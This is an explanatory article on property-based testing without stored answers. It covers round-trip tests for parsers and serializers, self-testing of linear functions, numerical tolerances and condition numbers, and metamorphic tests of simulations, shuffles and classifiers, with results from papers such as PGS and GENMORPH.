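| Do these linear equations have a solution? | A solution | Multipliers that turn the equations into 0 = 1 |

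Changing the task this way has drawbacks. A program can return the right length with a faulty division into piles, and the checker will reject it even though it solved the original exercise. The new output format also makes it impossible to reuse programs that return only the length. And somebody has to find a suitable witness for each task, which McConnell and colleagues call an art form that is still developing. A later section covers how many contest problems already have checkable answers.

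### Can a model check problems that it can't solve?

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared a model's ability to solve a problem ("generation") with its ability to write a property that correctly distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones ("verification"). The test used 100 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B, a fairly small open model from early 2025 that is far behind current ones.

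| Difficulty | Problems | Solved | Working property | Working property after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Medium | 34 | 23 | 31 | 32 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 26 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 63 | 87 | 93 |

The model solved 63% of the problems and wrote a working property for 87%. The gap was much wider on the hard problems, where it solved 32% and wrote a working property for 76%. The last column covers the properties left after He and colleagues discarded those that contradicted the example outputs in the problem statement. That step uses stored answers, so the 93% doesn't show how well properties work without them.

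Even the 87% may include checks that rely on an oracle, because He and colleagues use "property" broadly. In one of their examples, a ball-passing game, a player's score depends on a very large number of passes. The model's program used a shortcut, and the "property" compared its result with a direct simulation for games of up to 100 passes. This is a differential test against a slow second solution, and it is useful because the simulation is much easier to write correctly than the shortcut.

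A property can require very little when the output is only a number. In another example, the task is to find the lowest cost of making all the characters in a string of 0s and 1s equal. The model's conditions were that the result is never negative, is zero if the characters are already equal, and is positive otherwise. A program that returns 0 when the characters are equal and 1 otherwise meets all three. An additional check on an internal variable exposed the bug in the program being tested.

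PGS uses property failures to repair programs, not to train the model. In each round, one model writes five properties and 64 test inputs. The system runs the program and, among the inputs that violate a property, picks the one with the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). It sends this input, the wrong output and the violated property to the model that wrote the program, and prompts it for a corrected version. The process stops after at most five attempts. On LiveCodeBench, PGS raised the share of problems that the DeepSeek model solved from 64.4% to 76.5%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method.

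He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. With short failing examples but no properties, the system scored 67.2%. Adding the model's properties raised the score by only 1.3 percentage points. Discarding properties that contradicted the example outputs raised it by another 3.1 points, so unsound properties had apparently cancelled much of the benefit.

The properties also missed many wrong programs. Before any repairs, 25.3% of the programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. Half of these failed an inserted property check, but the other half, 12.6% of all programs, violated no property. Since 64.4% of the programs were correct, about one in six of those that ran normally and passed every check was wrong.

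## Parsers, serializers and other code with an inverse or a canonical form

Code that saves data and loads it again comes with a property to check, whereas for contest problems a model has to invent the properties. A *serializer*, or printer, turns a value in a program's memory into text or bytes, and a *parser* turns them back into a value. Hypothesis' *The Encode/Decode invariant* explains that such pairs suit property-based testing so well because they have a ready-made specification: encoding a value and then decoding it must return the original value.

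Run-length encoding, which turns `'110'` into `[('1', 2), ('0', 1)]`, can be checked with a round-trip test: decoding the output should return the original string. Such a test of a published implementation crashed on the empty string. Hypothesis's developers fixed that bug, then deleted the line that resets the count at each new character. The test then failed on `'110'`, which came back as `'1100'`. Similar tests found two bugs in the version-control system Mercurial and three in the web browser qutebrowser that could have caused data loss.

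Sakuma, Osborne and Elmer (2026), in *Hypothesis-awkward*, tested Awkward Array, a Python library for nested and irregular data. One of their tests, which saves an array in the Feather file format and loads it again, exposed a bug in another library, PyArrow, that has since been fixed. They also found 37 bugs in Awkward Array itself, 17 of them in conversions to and from other formats. In 24 of the 37, the library raised an error before the test compared anything, so almost any property would have caught the bug, given the unusual input needed to trigger it.

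Most code has no inverse to test. Naziri and colleagues found that a round trip was the main check in only 3.5% of the tests that an AI agent wrote for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. Jing and colleagues count 18% of the bugs in PBT-Bench as round-trip violations, even though the benchmark leaves out core encoding and decoding functions.

### Counting encoders and decoders

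Suppose there are four messages, 0 to 3, and four codes, also 0 to 3. There are $4^4 = 256$ possible encoders and 256 possible decoders, which make 65,536 pairs. To pass the round trip, an encoder must give every message a different code, which it can do in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways. Each of these encoders has exactly one decoder that reverses it, so 24 pairs pass, including the pair that leaves every message unchanged.

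The round trip therefore provides $\log_2(65{,}536/24) \approx 11.4$ of the 16 bits needed to single out one pair. The other 4.6 bits specify the format, or which code stands for which message. More tests can't supply them, because swapping two codes in both halves of the pair never changes the result of a round trip.

But the round trip does catch any loss of information. The other 232 encoders give at least two messages the same code, so no decoder can make them pass. mrrc's *Formal methods*, which documents the tests of a library for catalogue records, is slightly wrong when it warns that a writer that drops a field could pass if the parser drops it too. That pair would fail because the original record still has the field. But a writer that puts the wrong total length in the header could pass if the parser ignores it. The project checks for this separately by counting the bytes.

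If the decoder is fixed and correct, only one of the 256 encoders passes, so the same one-line property is now complete. Known examples of the right code for a message also help. One example reduces the 24 pairs to 6, a second reduces them to 2, and a third leaves only the correct pair.

A round trip thus proves that two halves are consistent, and it becomes strong when one half is independent of the other. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, describe an AI agent that tested a function for splitting a dictionary into chunks. The property was that putting the chunks back together gives the original dictionary. The function returned the first chunk over and over, so the test failed, and the maintainers merged a fix. Here the inverse is so simple that it is unlikely to share a bug with the function. (A function that returned everything as one chunk would pass,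 so the test also needs a limit on chunk size.)

The Roman-numeral converters from earlier show the difference. F# for Fun and Profit first tests the converter that replaces groups of letters, using a decoder that reverses those replacements. A programmer who believed that L means 100 and C means 50 would probably make the same mistake in both, and the test would then pass. The second test uses the same decoder with the digit-by-digit converter, which has less in common with it. That converter turns 4,000 into `M?`, which decodes to 1,001, so the property fails for 4,000. The 100 random tests still passed because none of them tried that number.

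A round-trip test also depends on its final comparison. Python treats `1.0` and `1` as equal, so the test can pass even if a number changes type. Sakuma and colleagues found four bugs in Awkward Array's equality function, which their round trips rely on. They test that function by checking that every array equals itself and that the order of the arguments doesn't matter. A function that always returns true would pass both checks, and every round trip would then pass unless the code crashed.

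### Print then parse, or parse then print

A test can start from a value or from text:

```python
parse(render(value)) == value
render(parse(text)) == text
```

The second version, which decodes and then encodes, often fails on correct code because many formats allow several ways to write the same value. JSON, for example, ignores most spaces. Hypothesis' *Another invariant to test for encoders* gives the input `[('0', 1), ('0', 1)]`, which decodes to `'00'` and then encodes to `[('0', 2)]`.

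One way to repair the property is to compare *canonical forms*. A canonical form is the one version chosen to represent all equivalent ones, and the code already provides a way to compute it:

```python
def canonical(text):
    return render(parse(text))
```

The repaired property is that `canonical` is idempotent. This adds little to the first round trip. If $v$ is the value that the text parses to, applying `canonical` twice gives

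$$\mathrm{render}(\mathrm{parse}(\mathrm{render}(v))) = \mathrm{render}(v),$$

which is what applying it once gives. The derivation assumes that equal values always print the same way. A printer that adds a timestamp breaks this property even if it is correct. The test is still useful because it runs the parser on text that the printer would never produce.

If each value has only one legal form, the second direction should require the parser to either reject the text or return a value that prints as exactly that text. Together with the first direction and a trusted printer, this determines the parser completely. The parser must return the original value for any text the printer can produce, and it must reject all other text because no value prints that way.

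*VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proves both round trips, from value to bits and back and from bits to value and back, for parsers of a compact binary format that 5G networks use. One setting in a 5G message has six allowed values, stored in three bits as 000 to 101, so 110 and 111 are illegal. A test that starts from the six values never produces the illegal codes, so it passes a parser that wrongly reads 110 as the sixth value. A test that starts from the bits catches the error, because the parser turns 110 into the sixth value, which is written back as 101.

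Even here, the strict property is sometimes too strong. A phone built for an older version of the standard must accept messages with newer fields and skip the fields it doesn't know, so those fields are missing when it prints the message again. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the parser flag these messages, and require only that the parsed result of a flagged message can be printed.

Converting a value to a lossy format and back may not return the original value. If a program prints prices to two decimal places, 3.14159 becomes `3.14`, and parsing that gives 3.14. A tester can instead require the result to be within 0.005 of the original, allowing for a tiny rounding error. Parsing `3.14` and printing it again must still give `3.14`. Compressed photographs also need a limit on the error, but it is harder to decide how much is acceptable.

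### Formatters

A code formatter has no inverse, because it deliberately discards the original layout. Two properties are easy to state. Formatting must be idempotent, and the formatted program must have the same syntax tree (the structure that a compiler extracts from the text):

```python
format(format(source)) == format(source)
syntax_tree(format(source)) == syntax_tree(source)
```

A formatter that returns its input unchanged passes both. A metamorphic relation rules it out, by changing the spacing in a way that doesn't affect the program and requiring the same result:

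```python
format(change_spacing(source)) == format(source)
```

The same reasoning applies to any code that computes a canonical form. The output must be equivalent to the input, and equivalent inputs must have the same output. Idempotence follows, since the output is equivalent to the input. These properties don't determine which of the equivalent versions to return. For fractions, it is enough to also check that the numerator and denominator have no common factor and that the denominator is positive. For program layout, a style guide determines the choice, so a formatter that indents with tabs when the guide requires spaces can still satisfy all three properties. Requiring equivalent inputs to have the same output also wrongly rejects formatters that are meant to keep some of the author's layout, such as blank lines.

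In *Property-based tests for Black*, Hatfield-Dodds runs the Python formatter Black on 1,000 randomly generated programs. Slides from EuroPython (2021) list bugs that the same program generator has found, including Black failing on files that end in a backslash and round-trip bugs in LibCST, a library that parses Python code while preserving its layout.

### Values that have no printed form

*Exploring Round-trip Properties in Property-based Testing* (Liu, 2023) describes testing a parser and printer for Lu, a small language used in a University of Pennsylvania course. The test generated a statement, printed it, parsed the output and compared the result with the original statement. With the course's generator, the test often caught deliberately inserted bugs in fewer than 20 trials.

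The developers then tried a generator derived automatically from the data types. It seemed to find bugs even faster, in one or two trials, but the test also failed on the correct code. The generator had produced variables whose name was the empty string, and no parser could read them back once they were printed.

They considered three solutions:

- *Add a precondition.* They ran the test repeatedly, collected the cases that failed on correct code, and excluded them. This works, but someone has to find all the cases.
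- *Discard any statement whose printed form doesn't parse.* This hides real bugs. One inserted bug made the printer write `nil` instead of `not`. The parser rejects the resulting code, so the test would discard exactly the cases that reveal the bug.
- *Make the printer refuse statements that have no valid printed form.* An empty name then leads to a refusal, while `nil` in place of `not` still leads to a failed test.

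Under the third solution, a printer that rejects every statement never fails the test. A tester can prevent this by also requiring the printer to accept statements from the more careful generator. Sakuma and colleagues restrict the generator instead. For the round trip through NumPy, for example, they generate only rectangular arrays with a single data type and no missing values.

### Wrong pairs that pass

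| Error | Check that catches it | Oracle-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves use the wrong byte order | A published example of the right bytes | No |
| The parser accepts illegal input, and each value has one legal form | Parse, print and compare with the input | Yes |
| The parser accepts illegal input, and values have several legal forms | Inputs that the standard's grammar forbids | No |
| The compressor doesn't compress | A size bound | Yes |
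| The cipher returns its input | The message must not appear in the output | Yes |
| The cipher scrambles the message in a non-standard way | Published test vectors | No |

*Byte order.* Suppose a file format stores whole numbers in four bytes with the most significant byte first, and a programmer reverses this:

```python
def encode(n):
    return n.to_bytes(4, "little")

def decode(data):
    return int.from_bytes(data, "little")
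```

Every number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 passes the round trip. A single example, that 1 becomes the bytes 0, 0, 0, 1, exposes the error, although the example of 0 would not. There is also an oracle-free property that works:

```python
(encode(a) < encode(b)) == (a < b)
```

Python compares bytes from left to right, and only one way of encoding all these numbers in four bytes preserves their order. But a programmer who misread the standard wouldn't think to test whether the encoder preserves order.

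JSON forbids a comma after the last item in a list. A printer never writes one, so printing a value and parsing the result can't reveal a parser that accepts `[1,2,]`. Parsing that text and printing it back does fail to reproduce it, but the same test also fails on the legal text `[1, 2]` if the printer leaves out the space. To tell the two cases apart, a tester needs the standard's grammar or a collection of files known to be invalid.

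*Compression.* This run-length encoder passes the round trip even with a correct decoder:

```python
def encode(s):
    return [(c, 1) for c in s]
```

In compression, a trusted decoder doesn't determine the encoder's output, because several codes can decode to the same text. For run-length encoding, requiring positive counts and different characters in neighbouring pairs leaves only one possible output. A general compressor has no such simple rule, but a tester can require that a short pattern repeated 10,000 times shrinks to a small fraction of its size. Requiring every output to be shorter than its input would be unsound, because there are $2^n$ messages of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones, so no lossless compressor can shrink them all.

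A test of an encryption function can require that no long piece of the message appears in the output. This rules out a cipher that returns its input, but not one that only flips every bit. No short list of such properties shows that a cipher is secure or that it matches the standard. To check a cipher against the standard, testers use *test vectors*, which are published keys and messages with the correct encrypted results.

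A round-trip test can miss a bug that encryption and decryption share, such as one in the encryption library OpenSSL. *Fix AES OCB encrypt/decrypt for x86 AES-NI* (Chernyakhovsky, Sedeño and Benjamin, 2022) explains that the code for both processed 96 bytes at a time, and an incorrect comparison made it skip the last 16 bytes of the final full chunk. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-2097 Detail*, those 16 bytes stayed readable if a program encrypted a message in place, writing the output over the original. Decrypting in place would then skip the same bytes and recover the whole message, so a round-trip test would pass. With separate memory for the output, the test would probably fail, because nothing would have written the missing bytes. The fix added test vectors of the lengths that trigger the bug.

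### Conformance to a standard

Even a proof of the round trip doesn't establish that the code follows a standard. All 24 pairs in the count above satisfy the round trip in both directions. *Narcissus* (2018) describes a system that proves the encoder and the decoder correct against a shared description of the format. The round trip follows from those proofs, but somebody still has to write the description correctly.

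Zhou and colleagues wrote their parser to follow the 5G encoding standard and used it as an oracle for 11 other parsers. They found 20 types of inconsistency, including parsers that accepted values outside the permitted range. They also demonstrated four attacks on two open-source implementations of 4G and 5G. The comparison is a differential test, and it found errors that many round-trip tests would miss.

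Published examples help only if the programmer reads them correctly. *serpent* (Jackson, 2013) corrects the documentation of secnet, a program for encrypted network connections. Its version of the Serpent cipher had all the bytes reversed. It could decrypt its own messages, so a round-trip test would pass, but a colleague quoted by Jackson calls it "compatible with nothing else". The program checked itself against published test vectors at startup, and a comment in the code gave correct byte order as the reason. Jackson had to keep the reversed version so that existing connections would keep working.

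Möller made the same mistake in Nettle, another encryption library, in 2001. The files of test vectors list the bytes in reverse order, and he took this to be part of the cipher, so Nettle's Serpent was incompatible with other implementations for almost ten years. When he fixed it, he added vectors from a second source that used the normal order. Linux also carried a reversed Serpent, under the name "tnepres", for about 17 years. In *crypto*, the patch that removed it, Biesheuvel attributes the reversal to what seems to have been another misreading of the specification.

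## Numerical, statistical and machine-learning code

Programmers often assume that numerical code lacks strong properties. The facts about the sine function that most people remember from school are indeed weak tests:

```python
sin(pi - x) == sin(x)
sin(-x) == -sin(x)
```

A function that always returns 0 satisfies both, and so does one that returns `sin(3 * x)`. The subtraction formulas are much stronger:

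$$\sin(x-y) = \sin x \cos y - \cos x \sin y, \qquad \cos(x-y) = \cos x \cos y + \sin x \sin y.$$

Suppose two continuous functions $S$ and $C$ satisfy these formulas in place of sine and cosine, and $S$ has slope 1 at zero. Then they must be sine and cosine. Setting $x = y$ in the first formula gives $S(0) = 0$. Setting $y = 0$ then gives $S(x) = S(x)\,C(0)$, so $C(0) = 1$, and setting $x = y$ in the second formula gives $C(x)^2 + S(x)^2 = 1$. The complex number $E(x) = C(x) + iS(x)$ therefore always lies on the unit circle, and the two formulas together become

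$$E(x-y) = E(x)/E(y).$$

The only continuous functions that do this are $E(x) = \cos kx + i \sin kx$ for some constant $k$. The slope of $S$ at zero is $k$, so $k = 1$.

Without the slope condition, a sine and a cosine that both take degrees would also satisfy the formulas, with $k = \pi/180$. A single test that `sin(0.001)` is very close to 0.001 catches that mistake. The cosine formula is also needed, because the sine formula alone leaves a constant free even if both functions have the right values and slopes at zero, as Key (2016) shows in *A functional equation for sines and cosines*. For example, $S(x) = x$ and $C(x) = 1$ satisfy the sine formula, as do the hyperbolic sine and cosine.

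### The linearity test

An equation can determine a function and still be a poor test, if most wrong programs violate it only on a few inputs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, gives two checks for a program that computes remainders. For division by 7 they are

$$f(x+1) = f(x) + 1, \qquad f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y),$$

where sums of outputs wrap around at 7 and sums of inputs wrap around at some large multiple of 7, such as $7 \cdot 2^{60}$. With $f(0) = 0$, the first equation determines every remainder. But consider a program that is right on the lower half of the inputs and adds 5 to the remainder on the upper half. It violates the first equation at only two of about 8 quintillion inputs, and the second for five-eighths of all random pairs.

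The second equation is the *linearity test*, which comes from *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994). Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove what passing it guarantees for functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, with addition modulo 2. If $f$ differs from every linear function on at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs, one random test fails with probability at least

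$$\min\left(\tfrac{2}{9}, \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

A different proof in the notes improves this to $\delta$. A function that differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs therefore fails at least one of 300 tests with 95% probability, whatever its errors look like. Most metamorphic relations have no known bound of this kind.

The proof constructs a corrected function $g$, where $g(x)$ is the most common value of $f(x+y) - f(y)$ over all $y$. If $f$ were linear, this difference would equal $f(x)$ for every $y$. The proof then assumes that $f$ fails fewer than 2/9 of the tests.

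1. More than two-thirds of the votes then agree with $g(x)$, for every $x$.
2. This makes $g$ exactly linear. For any $x$ and $y$, a random $z$ provides one vote each for $g(x)$, $g(y)$ and $g(x+y)$. Each vote is wrong less than a third of the time, so for some $z$ all three are right, and adding them up gives $g(x+y) = g(x) + g(y)$.
3. Wherever $f(x)$ differs from $g(x)$, at least half the tests that involve $x$ fail. So $f$ and $g$ can differ on at most twice the share of tests that fail.

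The same vote can correct a program's wrong outputs. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, $f(x+r) - f(r)$ for a random $r$ is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the program always fails on $x$.

The guarantee can be weaker for other kinds of numbers. The MIT notes give the example of rounding to the nearest multiple of 3 in arithmetic modulo 9. This function disagrees with every linear function on at least two-thirds of the inputs, yet it passes seven out of nine tests. Twenty tests would still catch it 99.3% of the time.

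Passing the test shows only that a program is close to some linear function, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) points out that it doesn't reveal which one. A program that should multiply by 7 but multiplies by 8 always passes. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, deal with this by adding a second check for programs that multiply $n$-bit numbers by a known $b$:

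$$P(x) + P(2^n - x) = b \cdot 2^n.$$

The right-hand side is $b$ in binary followed by $n$ zeros, so the tester needs no multiplication program. For $b = 7$ and $n = 4$, the outputs for 5 and 11 must add up to 112.

Checking a program without an oracle takes more tests. Devadas and Rubinfeld's proof requires 96 rounds of this check and about 709 of the linearity test to guarantee at least a three-quarters chance of rejecting a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs. Other proofs require fewer. With a trusted multiplier, 11 random comparisons would be enough.

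According to Warmbrand, testers of this type exist for modular multiplication and exponentiation, and for multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials. They are unlikely to detect an error that affects one input in a trillion.

### Tolerances

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but in Python `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false because of rounding. Tests of numerical code therefore have to accept results that are nearly equal, and somebody has to decide how large a difference to allow.

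*Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size* (Kiwi, Magniez and Santha) explains why one fixed tolerance seldom works. If the tolerance is small, good programs fail on large inputs because rounding errors are larger there. Near $10^{20}$, for example, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart. If the tolerance is large, bad programs pass on small inputs. In *GENMORPH*, Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023) ran the tool AutoMR, which treats an equation as satisfied if its two sides differ by less than 0.05. A sine function with errors of 0.01 would therefore pass `sin(pi - x) == sin(x)`.

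An equation is *stable* if every function that nearly satisfies it is close to one that satisfies it exactly. The linearity equation is stable when the tolerance is fixed. Kiwi and colleagues prove that if $f(x+y)$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x) + f(y)$ for integers in some range, then $f$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of a linear function on that range.

The answer changes if the tolerance grows in proportion to the inputs, as a programmer might well choose. Kiwi and colleagues give the counterexample $x \log_2(x+1)$, for which the two sides never differ by more than $x + y$ for positive inputs, although the function is not close to any linear one. In practice this may not matter much. If the tolerance is a millionth of $x + y$, a program that should return $7x$ could instead return

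$$7x + \frac{x \log_2(x+1)}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

At the largest 64-bit input, the error is about 64 millionths of $x$, which is many times the tolerance but still small.

*The stability of the sine and cosine functional equations* (Székelyhidi, 1990) proves stability for the addition formulas of sine and cosine. *Approximate checking of polynomials and functional equations* (Ergun, Kumar and Rubinfeld, 1996) shows how to check programs that approximately compute functions defined by such formulas. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) extends the linearity test to real-valued inputs.

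### Small residuals and large errors

A program that solves a system of linear equations $Ax = b$ has a complete postcondition, as long as the system has only one solution. The tester multiplies the program's answer $\tilde{x}$ by $A$ and compares the result with $b$. The difference $r = b - A\tilde{x}$ is called the *residual*, and for a large system it takes far less work to compute than a solution. With a tolerance, though, the check can accept an answer that is far off:

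$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.0001 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2.0001 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $(1, 1)$. The answer $(2, 0)$ satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001.

How far off an answer can be depends on the *condition number* of the matrix, $\kappa(A) = \|A\| \, \|A^{-1}\|$. Here $\|v\|$ is the largest entry of a list of numbers, ignoring signs, and $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which multiplying by $A$ can increase that. As *Error bounds for linear algebra, condition numbers, matrix norms, etc* shows, the bound takes two steps. Since $r = A(x - \tilde{x})$, the error is $A^{-1}r$, which is no larger than $\|A^{-1}\| \, \|r\|$. And since $b = Ax$, $\|b\|$ is at most $\|A\| \, \|x\|$. Together these give

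$$\frac{\|x - \tilde{x}\|}{\|x\|} \le \kappa(A) \, \frac{\|r\|}{\|b\|}.$$

In the example, $\|A\|$ is 2.0001 and $\|A^{-1}\|$ is 20,001, so the condition number is about 40,004. The relative residual is 0.00005, so the bound allows an error of up to 200%. The actual error is 100%. *Principles of backward error analysis* gives the rule of thumb that a calculation loses about two digits of accuracy when the condition number is 100.

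A stricter tolerance often fixes this. A good solver in ordinary double precision leaves a relative residual of around $10^{-16}$, so a test can reject anything above $10^{-12}$. Even for this matrix, an answer that passes is accurate to about four parts in 100 million. To know that, the tester needs an estimate of the condition number. Calculating it from the definition means inverting the matrix, which is more work than solving the system.

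It is also debatable whether $(2, 0)$ is wrong. It is the exact solution if the last entry of $b$ is 2 instead of 2.0001. If $b$ comes from measurements with an error of 0.001, both answers are consistent with the data. *Conditioning of linear systems* says that a solver can only be expected to solve a nearby problem exactly, and by that standard the task requires only a small residual.

Other solvers too can return an inaccurate answer that has a small residual. Substituting $x = 1.1$ into $(x-1)^{10} = 0$ leaves a residual of only $10^{-10}$, although the solution is 1.

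Checking relations between runs may add little to good tests of linear algebra. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (Saha and Kanewala, 2020) added 16 metamorphic relations to automatically generated tests of four Java classes, and the mutation scores rose. But compared with the developers' own tests, the relations caught additional mutants in only one class. One example test raises a matrix $A$ to the power 1,293, does the same with $A \cdot A$, and requires equal results. Correct code would fail this test for most matrices, but it passes here because the matrix has no rows or columns.

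### Simulations

Physics provides many properties for checking simulations. In a simulation of planets around a star, the total energy, momentum and angular momentum must stay constant. Rotating the starting positions and velocities must rotate the result. If the program reverses every velocity at the end and runs for the same time again, the planets must return to their starting points.

A simulation in which nothing moves satisfies all of these. A test can rule it out by also requiring the centre of mass to move at the speed implied by the total momentum, provided that momentum isn't zero.

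A wrong physical constant is harder to catch. Suppose the program's gravitational constant is 10% too large. Its output is correct for a system in which every mass is 10% larger, so it still obeys the conservation laws and symmetries. A test that calculates energy with the correct constant would catch the error on an elongated orbit, but not on a circular one, where the distance to the star never changes. Comparing the simulated year with the real one exposes the error, because the simulated Earth would go around the Sun in 348 days.

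Conservation laws can also reject correct code. Many simulations advance in small time steps and are only approximately right. For a weight on a spring, the simplest such method, named after Euler, is

```python
x, v = x + h * v, v - h * x
```

Each step multiplies the energy, which is proportional to `x*x + v*v`, by exactly $1 + h^2$. With $h = 0.01$, the energy grows by 10.5% over 1,000 steps even though the code has no bug. A better property is that halving the step and doubling the number of steps should roughly halve this growth, and here it falls to 5.1%. If a programmer writes `v + h * x` by mistake, the growth over the same total time does not approach zero as the step shrinks. A spring with the wrong stiffness still passes if the test takes the stiffness from the program.

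A tester can also choose the answer first. For a program that finds a function $u$ with $u'' = s$, the tester picks $u(x) = \sin x$, differentiates it twice to get $s(x) = -\sin x$, and checks that the program recovers $u$ from $s$. This is a round trip in which one direction, differentiation, is easy. It can reveal a wrong constant in the program's equation, but only if the tester uses the correct constant when computing $s$.

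### Programs with random outputs

For a program that makes random choices, a single output often can't be wrong. This function is meant to shuffle a list so that every order is equally likely:

```python
def shuffle(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        j = randrange(len(xs))
        xs[i], xs[j] = xs[j], xs[i]
```

The shuffle always returns a permutation of its input, but it is biased. For three items, the loop has 27 equally likely sequences of choices, which can't be divided evenly among the six possible orders. The order `[2, 1, 3]` comes up in 5 of the 27 cases, or 18.5% of the time instead of 16.7%.

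To detect this, a test has to count. In 6,000 fair shuffles, `[2, 1, 3]` appears 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 29. The test raises an alarm if the count is too far from 1,000, and the tester has to choose how far:

| Shuffles | Alarm beyond | False alarms on a fair shuffle | Biased shuffle caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3 standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 79% |
| 6,000 | 5 standard deviations | about 1 in 1.7 million | 13% |
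| 20,000 | 5 standard deviations | about 1 in 1.7 million | 97% |

If each test raises a false alarm once in 370 runs, a project with 100 independent tests of this kind would see at least one false alarm in 24% of its runs. A wider limit makes false alarms rarer but misses more bugs, unless the test also draws more samples. Detecting a bias half as large takes about four times as many samples. A tester can make the result repeatable by fixing the starting point of the random number generator, but the test then checks only one sequence of random choices.

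Correct frequencies don't guarantee randomness either. A function that goes through the six orders in a fixed cycle gives almost perfect counts.

### Classifiers and other learned programs

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Even a correctly written classifier makes some wrong predictions, so a wrong prediction doesn't prove that the code has a bug. Testers therefore use metamorphic relations. For example, changing the order of the features in all the data shouldn't change any prediction, and renaming the classes should rename the predictions in the same way.

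Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021), in *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing*, measured how many mutants such relations reject in three programs. BBMap finds where short pieces of DNA or RNA belong in a genome. IBk is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new item the most common label among its closest known examples. LingPipe finds biomedical terms in text.

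| Program | Relations | Weakest | Strongest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBMap | 8 | 3% | 60% | 21% |
| IBk | 11 | 8% | 34% | 13% |
| LingPipe | 10 | 58% | 86% | 67% |

These figures are probably too high for subtle bugs, because Srinivasan and Kanewala left out every mutant whose output matched the original's on their test inputs. They also left out mutants that crashed or ran too long, which may be easier to catch.

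The relations overlap a lot. Srinivasan and Kanewala ranked them by usefulness on a separate set of mutants. The top three relations for BBMap and the top two for IBk caught most of the mutants that the full sets caught, and adding one more relation raised the share caught by less than 5%.

The combined strength of metamorphic relations for testing nearest-neighbour classifiers is uncertain. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, ran 11 relations on 709 mutants and rejected 105 of them, or 14.8%. An earlier study by Xie and colleagues had rejected 19 of 24 mutants with the same relations. Saha and Kanewala suggest that those 24 were unrepresentative, but their own results are inconsistent. One tool produced 609 of the 709 mutants, and the relations rejected 43.6% of a random 100 of these. Even if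 all 105 rejected mutants came from that tool, a random 100 should contain only about 17 of them.

Most of these relations apply to any sensible classifier, so they can be expected to miss some faults. A program that always predicts class 0 gives the same predictions after the features are reordered. It fails when class 0 is renamed, and renaming classes was the strongest relation for IBk, but a program that measures distance with the wrong formula can satisfy both relations. A property specific to the method is much stronger. If the program also returns the neighbours it used, no other training example may be closer to the input than those neighbours. Together with the distance formula and a rule for ties, this property determines the prediction.

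The code that trains neural networks has a strong property too. Training needs the *gradient*, which says how fast the error $L$ changes with each of the network's weights $w$. A tester can estimate it by changing one weight slightly in both directions:

$$\frac{L(w+h) - L(w-h)}{2h}.$$

For $L(w) = w^3$ at $w = 2$, the gradient is 12, and with $h = 0.001$ the estimate is 12.000001. This check catches almost any mistake in the gradient code, but it takes $L$ as given. (Tests of deep learning libraries, which often compare two ways of running the same network, come up in the next section.)

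Property tests don't show that a trained model is accurate. Slightly darkening a photograph shouldn't change the label a model gives it, but even a correctly trained model will sometimes change the label, so a test can only set a limit on how often this happens. A model that gives every photograph the same label would pass this test. Measuring accuracy requires photographs with known labels, which are stored answers.

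### Which numerical tasks have strong properties

Low mutation scores don't prove that a numerical function lacks strong properties. Ayerdi and colleagues' tool, GENMORPH, searches automatically for metamorphic relations, and they tried it on 23 Java methods. Its scores for four of them were very uneven, although each has a short set of properties that determines it:

| Function | Mutants rejected | Relations without false alarms | Properties that determine it |
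|---|---|---|---|
| `sin` | 60% | 70% | The subtraction formulas, with cosine, and the slope at zero |
| `acos` | 9% | 5% | `cos(acos(y)) == y`, with results from 0 to π |
| `log10` | 6% | 3% | `10 ** log10(x) == x` |
| mean | 0% | 88% | The differences from the mean add up to 0 |

Ayerdi and colleagues counted a relation as rejecting nothing if it ever raised a false alarm. Nearly all the relations for `acos` and `log10` did, possibly because of special floating-point values such as infinity. For the mean, most relations were valid but useless. GENMORPH also searches only for relations between two runs of the same function, so it could not find the subtraction formulas, which involve several runs and a second function.

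The properties in the last column still need tolerances, and conditioning can make the properties less sensitive to errors. For example, the cosine is nearly flat at 0, so if `acos(1)` returned 0.00000001 instead of 0, its cosine would round to exactly 1 in double precision and the test would pass.

Properties can check arithmetic, linear algebra, equation solving and the standard mathematical functions well, up to an error that depends on the tolerance and the conditioning. They can partly check random sampling, but this takes many runs and occasionally raises false alarms. They work poorly for tasks whose right answer depends on facts about the world. For example, doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work with a formula whose constants were fitted to data from other patients. A tester can check that the estimate falls as blood creatinine rises, but a mistyped constant would usually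 pass this check. Finding the mistake requires the published formula or a patient whose result is already known.

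## Stateful programs, databases and compilers

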